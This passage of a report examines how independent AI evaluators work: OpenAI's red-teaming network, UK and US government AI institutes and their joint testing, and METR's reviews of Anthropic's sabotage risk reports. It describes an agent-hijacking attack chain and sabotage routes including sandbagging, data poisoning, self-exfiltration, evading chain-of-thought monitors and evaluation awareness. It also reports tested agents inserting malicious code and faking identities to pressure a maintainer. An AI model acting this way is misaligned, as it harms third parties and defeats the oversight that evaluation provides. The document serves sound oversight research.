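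OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions external jailbreak testing and human red teaming, but it is unclear how much of this work now goes to network members. OpenAI increasingly automates the search for faults. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's automated red teamer succeeded in 84 per cent of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

### How a campaign works

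*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign, its word for a test of one model or one type of risk. Staff usually choose the priority risks because they know the model and the internal results, though outsiders can later refine or widen the list. Staff then select the testers and decide which version of the model to give them.

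The instructions may describe the model's known limits, its safeguards and the risks to focus on. Testers can often explore as they like in an open-ended search, but in a structured one, staff may set the subject, the type of attacker to imagine and the format of the results. Testers usually submit their prompts and the model's answers, with a category, a severity rating and notes on how they chose the rating.

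OpenAI then decides whether each example breaks one of its policies, and whether to change the policy or the model. It turns some examples into automated tests. For instance, red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for this.

The ChatGPT agent campaign is a more detailed example. ChatGPT agent browses the web and carries out tasks, and OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat it as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reports that all 16 network members had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety campaigns. They used a pre-release version with early safeguards. Each chose a scoring guide based on OpenAI's analysis of how an attack might proceed, and tried to get the system to score as high as possible on it.

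The members made 179 submissions. They considered 110 of these unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a look, including 25 in which the system seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The difference between 110 and 16 may be reasonable, since an answer can break a rule without giving anyone much help. But OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds or say how many of the 16 cases it fixed and how many it allowed. Outsiders therefore can't check its decisions, and nothing in the published account indicates that the red teamers could either.

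### Pay, ownership and confidentiality

OpenAI pays network members for the projects they join, but its page gives no rate and does not state who owns the findings. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement, and a project may stay confidential indefinitely. Members can still publish their other research.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts with outsiders who assess models before release. These are the closest published terms to those for network members, who may have signed something different. Under these contracts, the assessor's work and even the terms of the agreement are OpenAI's confidential information. Assessors either keep the right to use their work for non-commercial research or receive that right from OpenAI under licence, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. Assessors must submit any publication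 for written approval.

Confidential information also includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If an assessor finds a serious fault in an early version and OpenAI fixes it before launch, that version may never become public, so a year later the assessor may still need approval to describe the fault. Without that description, readers can't tell how close OpenAI came to releasing a dangerous model, or whether its own tests had missed the problem. One of the quoted clauses ends the confidentiality duty after two years, except for trade secrets.

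About a month after GPT-4's launch, more than a dozen members of its red team spoke to Murgia, many under their own names. Many thought OpenAI had been rigorous. But Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called for much more robust evaluations before AI systems got access to the internet, and Heather Frase of Georgetown University wanted a public ledger of incidents. Anyone could discuss these risks by then, and neither expert disclosed a dispute with OpenAI over the evidence for releasing GPT-4.

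### Contractors and crowds

Amazon hires specialist firms to red-team its Nova models. Amazon (2025) reports that ActiveFence, a company with more than 150 experts in AI safety and content moderation, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories. The consultancy Deloitte tested what the models could do in biology, and Nemesys Insights specialises in national security risks. Amazon chose its partners partly for their red-teaming work with other AI developers.

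Firms like these can employ people who test models full time and learn to compare different companies' systems. A firm with several clients can also survive losing one. However, if developers look for firms that have worked with other developers, a firm that falls out with one client may find it harder to win the next. Amazon's figures show how much work ActiveFence did, but not whether anyone at ActiveFence assessed Amazon's case for releasing the models.

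Public exercises use far more people and require less of each participant. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by size and participants' expertise. It classes two as using crowdworkers, people without specialist expertise whom organisers recruit in large numbers. One is a public challenge run by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. The other is a 2022 exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, in which between 100 and 999 participants worked individually. A 2025 exercise by Zou and colleagues had at least 1,000 participants.

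Having many testers helps because red teaming aims at coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) defines as a comprehensive view of the harms a system could cause. A thousand people with different languages and jobs will try things that 16 biosafety experts would not think of. But *Security practices in AI development* (2025), citing a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues, warns that crowdworkers test the easiest flaws, while the experts come mainly from universities and AI companies. Crowds are therefore useful for finding common faults, but people are unlikely to become evaluators by spending an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot.

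### Three purposes of outside assessment

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum set out three purposes that outside assessors can serve. They require quite different things from the developer.

| Purpose | What outsiders do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, check whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from results to conclusion | Exact test procedures and scoring rules; for the reasoning, the safety claims, the evidence and the criteria for decisions |
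| Robustness | Test safety claims with methods of their own, or try to defeat the safeguards | A representative version of the model, and documentation of its known abilities and weaknesses |
| Supplementation | Add specialist knowledge or extra capacity to the developer's own testing | A clear brief and enough context to do the work |

The Frontier Model Forum classes attacks on safeguards under robustness, which was part of the purpose of the ChatGPT agent campaign. But the red teamers used OpenAI's scoring guides and contributed to OpenAI's own testing, which is close to what the Forum calls supplementation. The Forum describes supplementation as "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model" than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity.

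A virologist can supply evidence for a developer's safety claim without knowing what the claim will be. Suppose she writes a difficult prompt and rates the model's answer as dangerous. The developer adds the prompt to a test set and runs it on later versions. OpenAI used one such set, made of prompts from biosafety red teamers, and found that ChatGPT agent avoided unsafe answers 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for an earlier model. The company combined this figure with evidence about its filters, account bans and security to argue that the remaining risk was low enough. Nobody has asked the virologist whether 87.9 per cent is enough, or whether the other safeguards would make up for the remaining unsafe answers.

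OpenAI set out its full argument for releasing ChatGPT agent in an internal Safeguards Report. It published a summary and withheld details that included information useful to attackers. An internal advisory group relied on the full report when it found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI does not mention showing the full report to the red teamers.

OpenAI has used outsiders to confirm its findings in other work. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous someone else could make them. According to OpenAI, outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and it changed the final process in response to their comments. The company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. The reviewers had to judge whether the tests supported the conclusions, which is much closer to an auditor's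 job than red-teaming is.

### What red teamers learn

Red teaming teaches experts to apply their subject to models. A biologist knows where beginners usually fail in the laboratory, and can learn to tell when a model's confident answer would mislead someone. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They reported an average success rate of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. But OpenAI notes that the model gave incorrect details that could delay people with some experience by months. Someone without laboratory experience could easily have missed those errors and overestimated the danger.

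Experts who take part in several campaigns also learn how models fail and how their failures change over time. The 16 network members had this experience. But OpenAI recruits people largely for what they already know, and someone who tests models for five or ten hours a year will not learn much more. Ahmad and colleagues expect red-teaming to get harder, because judging the risks of a more capable model's answers requires more knowledge.

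Judging whether evidence supports a conclusion is a separate skill. Network members could practise it on OpenAI's own study of whether ChatGPT agent helps novices. Members without a biosafety background first tried out the study's methods, and a contractor then recruited participants with backgrounds in other sciences and engineering. Participants took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without.

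On one agent, the average score was 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On the other, the averages were 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one. When it argued that the safeguards were sufficient, it wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift".

The results are decent evidence against a large effect in that setting, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one, which might still matter when the possible harm is severe. The quizzes lasted an hour each, whereas OpenAI assumes in its own analysis that an attacker would have to use the system for weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledges that such exercises are "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions". A reviewer could raise all these points without bypassing any safeguards.

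Red teamers also get little practice in examining a company's procedures. OpenAI claimed that if its filters let harmful assistance through, it would detect and respond to the misuse before it led to severe harm. To test its enforcement process, the company ran two days of red teamers' traffic through it, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. The red teamers were only test cases. An auditor would have asked whether the staff knew that the accounts belonged to testers, how long the bans took, and whether the process would have picked out the same people among ordinary users, none of which is in OpenAI's published description.

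*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing red teaming, which raises concerns that red teaming may sometimes be performative. This criticism seems too harsh for the ChatGPT agent campaign, which gave OpenAI specific problems to review and fix, but it applies better when a company cites the number of testers or prompts as though it were a safety result. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for what testers find.

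### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements allow deeper testing because they let it share information it would otherwise keep private. It has given some outside organisations models with fewer safeguards, selected internal results and direct access to a model's chain of thought, which can reveal that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI also gave red teamers access to GPT-4 months before its public release, early enough to change the model. Ahmad and colleagues add that publishing a new way past a safeguard could help criminals.

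These are good reasons to keep attack methods and unreleased products secret, but weaker reasons to let a developer approve everything an outsider publishes. OpenAI reviews assessors' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gives it a say over whether criticism of its own claims is accurate. An indefinite agreement can also last long after the developer has launched the product and fixed the fault. A time-limited redaction right, like the one the AI Evaluator Forum allows for embedded evaluators, could protect secrets while leaving testers in control of their conclusions.

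Testers can get approval to publish. METR, which tested early models under confidentiality, published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it, and the evaluation groups Apollo Research and Irregular have published similar work. These reports are good evidence that confidential testing can inform the public, but readers can't tell from them what changed during review.

### The four tests

Red-teaming networks draw on skilled people, and those who take part repeatedly probably get better at finding faults in models and safeguards. But most members start as experts in another subject, and the work gives them little practice in assessing a whole safety argument.

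Members can get much better access to models than researchers who receive credits, especially before release. They may also learn about safeguards that ordinary users never hear of. But OpenAI decides what to show them for each campaign, and they can contribute without seeing the internal results and reasoning behind its safety claims.

The main weakness of OpenAI's network is its members' limited freedom. Even when members can explore as they like, OpenAI decides which findings count as violations and binds the members to confidentiality. They can criticise the company in public, but may be unable to reveal the evidence that would make their criticism convincing.

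Members' access may also not continue from one project to the next, because OpenAI decides whom to invite to each. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give testers an advantage in their research or business, which is a reason to want another invitation. Many members have other careers, so they may lose little income if they lose their place, and they keep their expertise. But they could then use only the public product to check whether OpenAI had fixed a fault they had found.

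## Government AI institutes and their joint testing exercises

Members of a red-teaming network depend on the developer for their invitation, their pay and their permission to publish. Governments pay for their own AI institutes, so a developer cannot end an institute's work by removing it from a list of testers. The developer can still decline to share a model, however, and as of late 2026 neither British nor American law required developers to give these institutes access before release.

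### The British and American institutes

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK's AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November. It is a directorate of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

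The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the institute's first two years of tests. By the time it came out in December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and found all of them still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

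The American counterpart is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the Commerce Secretary planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

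ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which would be roughly $80 million. The centre got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been its acting director.

### Access by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. The US centre also works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch,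 although the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 the same month. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not check what the administration was asking of companies.

The UK institute's access became uncertain that same month. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without sending it to the institute, which it had never done before. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this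 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

In October the Trump administration dropped its request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could then share models with the institute again, but were not obliged to. The institute had the same staff and budget throughout. Its access depended on both the developers and a foreign government with influence over them.

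Both institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's consent. In 2026 the US centre assessed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The AI Security Institute found that these two performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an institute lost access to closed models, it could still use open-weight models to learn roughly what the best closed models could do some months before. But it would learn little about the safeguards on the newest closed models, and developers' safety claims usually rely on those safeguards.

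### Two flaws in ChatGPT agent

The US centre tested the whole ChatGPT agent product for security faults, rather than only the model inside it, and found two previously unknown flaws. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other safeguards.

The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a known technique that corrupts the information an agent is working from. Under certain conditions, the combined attack could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

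This went beyond ordinary red teaming because the testers refuted the engineers' argument that each flaw was harmless given the other protections. They showed that the argument failed when an attacker combined several flaws. However, it was an internal judgement that OpenAI had not published as a safety claim.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute versions that did not refuse requests, and let it read the chain of thought of the model that monitors for misuse. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. OpenAI had said publicly that these safeguards made ChatGPT agent safe enough to release, so the institute's work was directly relevant to a published claim. But a list of fixed faults does not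 show whether the institute agreed with that claim after the fixes.

The public learned about both tests largely from the developer, OpenAI, which presented them as examples of how its voluntary agreements had improved security. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. These accounts probably describe real successes fairly, but a company choosing examples has little reason to include a finding that it disputed or could not fix.

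The UK institute has also published unwelcome findings. On 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers could not buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute disclosed this a week later and named both developers. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), it also changed its evaluation protocols because the agents had acted against real people and organisations. The incident therefore reflected badly on the institute's precautions as well as on the models.

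### Who controls a test

Smaller institutes can depend on larger ones as well as on developers. Adan and colleagues study this dependence with the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence).

The paper divides power into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how. An evaluator may set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, or may only supply tasks, data or translations under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. The paper considers an evaluator to control a foundation grant for the funded period, but not credits that a provider can withdraw.

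Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including how long the access lasts and whether the evaluator runs the model itself or receives someone else's results. Adequacy concerns whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. Independence, as defined at the start, is the outcome that the other three are meant to explain.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. The network formed in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested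 whether AI agents would leak sensitive data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

The institutes ran the exercises to improve testing methods, so they are not checks on any developer's safety claim, but they do show how the institutes divide the work. In the table below, "designed" means the institute contributed something new, such as tasks, measures or test variations. "Supported" means it only translated, annotated or helped with the analysis.

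| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led a part and ran models | Led a part and ran models |
| Japan | Led a part and ran models | Supported |
| Australia | Designed and ran models | Designed and ran models |
| France | Designed | Designed and ran models |
| South Korea | Supported | Designed and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Supported | Supported and ran models |
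| Kenya | Supported | Designed |
| Canada | Supported | Supported |
| United States | Supported | Did not take part |

The table leaves out the pilot because its report names only the three lead institutes, those of Singapore, the UK and the US. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. National wealth does not fully explain which other institutes ran them, since Canada, like Kenya, has no record of doing so.

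### Kenya's two exercises

In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute annotated the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili part of the analysis. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot, and wrote the annotation guide and the tool that calculated the scores. The Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models, and the models sometimes gave partial harmful instructions despite a disclaimer. But Kenya had not chosen the models or the measures, and Adan and colleagues found no documentation that its role was independent.

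In July, Kenya built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools for the agents to use. France was the only other non-lead institute to contribute new tasks. Kenya also translated and annotated data, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, using its own framework for scoring and analysis. Of the four non-lead institutes that did substantial design work in this exercise, only Kenya has no record of running a model. The paper raises its rating of Kenya's independence to "minimal".

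| Dimension | What the paper asks of a joint exercise | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over design | Each participant leads at least one type of harm or task, including its scoring | Partly met: new tasks, but no control of scoring |
| Power over infrastructure | Each participant gets models and computing power directly | Not met |
| Access | Written terms that last several years | No public record of any |
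| Adequacy | Tasks match local risks, and automated scoring works in each language | Partly met: local tasks, but unreliable scoring in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Participants can publish separately and reuse what they helped to build | Partly met: credit as co-authors, but no documented right to reuse or rerun the tests |

Automated scorers in this exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories they did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If a Kenyan annotator notices that the scorer keeps marking a convincing Kiswahili phishing message as harmless, she can correct the label. But she needs someone to run the test to find out whether the agent would write the same message again, or whether a newer model still does it. The published reports show only Singapore running tests for Kenya's tasks.

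Kenya clearly gained experience between the two exercises, and the fraud tasks might not have existed without it. The exercises probably worked if the aim was to train people, but as far as the documents show, they did not leave Kenya able to check a model without Singapore's help.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African projects from between November 2022 and December 2025, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. They rate three others, Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, as partly independent. African researchers controlled the design of these three but depended on outside infrastructure, including credits from AI companies. Uhura tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages, and OpenAI supplied free credits for it and employed several of the co-authors.

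Only two projects rate "high", and they show that independence does not have to be expensive, at least for small models. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. SAfriSenti, a project at South African universities, had no outside funding and relied mainly on university computers and volunteers.

The paper's central finding is that teams with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result is almost inevitable because the paper's rating scale defines "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a team in that position cannot rate "high". The useful evidence is how often African teams were in that position, and that the joint exercises put some institutes from rich countries in a similar one.

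The two highly independent projects also had an easier task than an evaluator of a frontier developer. Sunbird trained and tested its own speech recognition models, and SAfriSenti adapted existing models to judge the sentiment of tweets. Neither project needed a company to grant it access, and neither was disputing a company's safety claim.

A Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer medical questions, came closer to doing so. The critics argued that the test gave expert opinion too much weight compared with stronger evidence, overlooked tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. Assurance requires this kind of skill, which is judging whether a measurement supports the conclusion that people will draw from it. The critics needed only public documents to make their case, but they would have needed access to a model to run the alternative they proposed.

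### The limits of a study of documents

The paper's ratings come from public reports, which may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than the other institutes' work. When Adan and colleagues record that Kenya ran no models, they mean that no report mentions Kenya running any. The reports also can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models and could not, or had agreed to specialise in something else. The authors plan to interview staff who were involved, which could settle this.

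Contracts between institutes and providers are mostly secret, so the paper infers the terms of access from what outsiders can see. The twelve projects are those found that met the paper's criteria, not a representative sample. Three researchers coded every case and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises is counted in both the African and the network cases, which weakens the comparison between them.

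These limits matter most for claims about why each institute had its role. The records are much better evidence that Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three exercises, because the reports state this directly.

### Does public money settle the question?

Government institutes are publicly funded, so their staff do not depend on developers' money as contractors and academics with credits do, and may find it easier to report bad news. In late November 2026, the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, whose office published the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. An evaluator paid by developers might have hesitated to say this so plainly.

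But money cannot replace an unreleased model. By the paper's own rule, evaluators do not control a resource that a provider can withdraw at will. When the UK institute tests a closed model before release, it is therefore in much the same position as Uhura, using its own test design on someone else's model. The institute has far more bargaining power than Uhura did, because a prime minister can complain to a company and Parliament can change the law. Even so, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without the institute's tests.

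Public funding also exposes evaluators to political pressure. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre assesses risks from AI but also represents US interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A damaging report on an American model could strengthen the case for such regulation, which gives the centre a reason to withhold damaging findings, whoever pays for its tests.

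ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In August, Congress began asking why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain systems performed. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. The centre still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Such guidance may help other evaluators, but the public cannot learn from it whether a particular model is safe.

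A law giving institutes the right to test models before release would remove the developer's power to refuse. Protecting an institute from its own government would require separate rules on who appoints the director and who decides what to publish.

### The four tests

The two institutes provide the best evidence so far that access can produce people skilled at finding faults in safeguards and in the reasoning behind them. They are also trying to spread this skill. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers how to choose and run existing tests, but not tests of safeguards and agents or how to interpret results, so a newcomer could follow it closely and still not know how to judge a safety claim.

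The institutes can get deeper access than ordinary researchers do, including to model versions that do not refuse requests and to the reasoning of a developer's safety monitor. The known examples mostly involve access to models and safeguards, and testers can find faults in these without seeing the developer's whole internal case for release.

The UK institute has published findings that embarrass developers, although some of its work became public through the developers' own accounts. The American centre appears less free to do this, mainly because of its ties to the White House. In the joint exercises, Kenya could publish its analysis but had to follow rules that other institutes set.

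Government AI institutes are better placed to continue their work than researchers with credits or members of a red-teaming network, because they would keep their staff and budget after a dispute with a developer. They could still test released and open-weight models. But they need the developer's continued consent to test models before release, when a finding could still change the developer's decision.

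## METR's reviews of developers' risk claims

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has come closer to auditing than government institutes, which mainly look for faults in models and safeguards. Since October 2025 it has reviewed documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It reads material that the public cannot see and publishes its opinion of the evidence. METR has no legal powers and takes no money from AI companies, so its work helps show how independent an evaluator can be when it has other funding but still needs the developer's permission to see non-public material.

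### From early tests to written reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. The team had already tested GPT-4 before its release, but OpenAI's system card says the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. METR has said that its early tests of unreleased models were confidential and that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

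By 2025 METR was also examining companies' own evidence. It was one of the outside assessors of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, and for GPT-5 it asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions its evaluation depended on. It used a similar list in October 2025 for its first review of an Anthropic risk report. Four more reviews followed, in March, May, October and November 2026. In these reviews Anthropic makes an argument and METR criticises it, a narrower job than independently deciding what the risks are and building a case.

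### The first review: claim and evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means an AI system acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company's control.

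Three general claims supported the conclusion:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The claims partly back each other up. If the third is wrong and the model has dangerous goals, it may still be too unreliable to act on them or too clumsy to avoid detection.

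METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the evidence its staff saw over about ten weeks. Most of it, such as test results and observations of the models in use, was public or soon would be. Anthropic also shared the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

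METR then asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on its list, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and that there was no known reason for the model's chain of thought to look misleadingly innocent. After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a deceptive persona staff had noticed in early versions of the model, the increase in computing power between models, training that might have affected the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

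METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This was a good check, but METR managed to interview only one person before publishing, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

### An answer that Anthropic had to correct

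In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought, but this turned out to be doubtful. The answer was important to the safety argument because Anthropic's monitors check the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing it down.

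When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later publicly described how it had dealt with such pressure in several models. METR attributed Anthropic's first answer to miscommunication inside the company.

The hopeful view of structured access predicts this sort of result. Outsiders found a weak point in the evidence for a safety claim, and the developer changed the text supporting the claim. The outsiders found it by asking about a fact the argument depended on and pressing for more than a short answer. A red teamer with excellent access to the model, but not to the people who trained it, would probably have missed it.

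### Agreements, disagreements and redactions

METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also agreed with Anthropic's assessment of all nine pathways and with the first of the three general claims, and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It still recorded three significant issues and nine minor ones.

The first significant issue was that Opus 4 might be able to hide bad goals without reasoning in words. Training could have made concealment almost instinctive, leaving nothing suspicious in the chain of thought. The second was evaluation awareness, which is when a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling this out. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and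 without any precautions a model might already be able to do it.

Some of the minor issues METR raised were also worth catching. Anthropic had cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign of its limited abilities. But a very capable model can be easy to jailbreak, and METR thought ease of jailbreaking had almost nothing to do with ability.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of them before publication, which improved its report. But readers of the final review can see that problems existed without learning what most of them were, so they can't judge how good Anthropic's first attempt was.

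Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its own report, covering details of how it filters data, trains models and conducts internal research. METR agreed that these details were commercially sensitive or open to misuse. The redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned the extra computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a public statement that it had shared an estimate of the extra computing power, and some details of the differences between the models. METR could not verify the estimate.

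Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, but it changed nothing. METR understood informally that the purpose was to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions. When METR published its own review, it acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

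### A survey of 16 employees

The March 2026 review covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. This time, METR published one review of the report as it had first received it and another of a revised version, so readers could see what its criticism had changed.

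The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. It focused on AI research, where it thought automation would show early, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show this because Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

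METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this survey in detail. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 per cent, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them expected it, even though the risk would have been far from very low.

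The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its introduction described it as one of the company's main inputs for ruling the danger threshold in or out, and a label above the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic asked them to clarify their answers, but did not ask those whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them.

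METR also doubted that Anthropic's staff could accurately judge the model's effect on their own work. In a randomised trial METR had run, experienced open-source software developers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them, according to its *Why donate?*. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overstated what the model could do, so this bias would not have made the model look too safe. But METR was especially sceptical that the staff could guess how much more someone could get out of a model they had hardly used.

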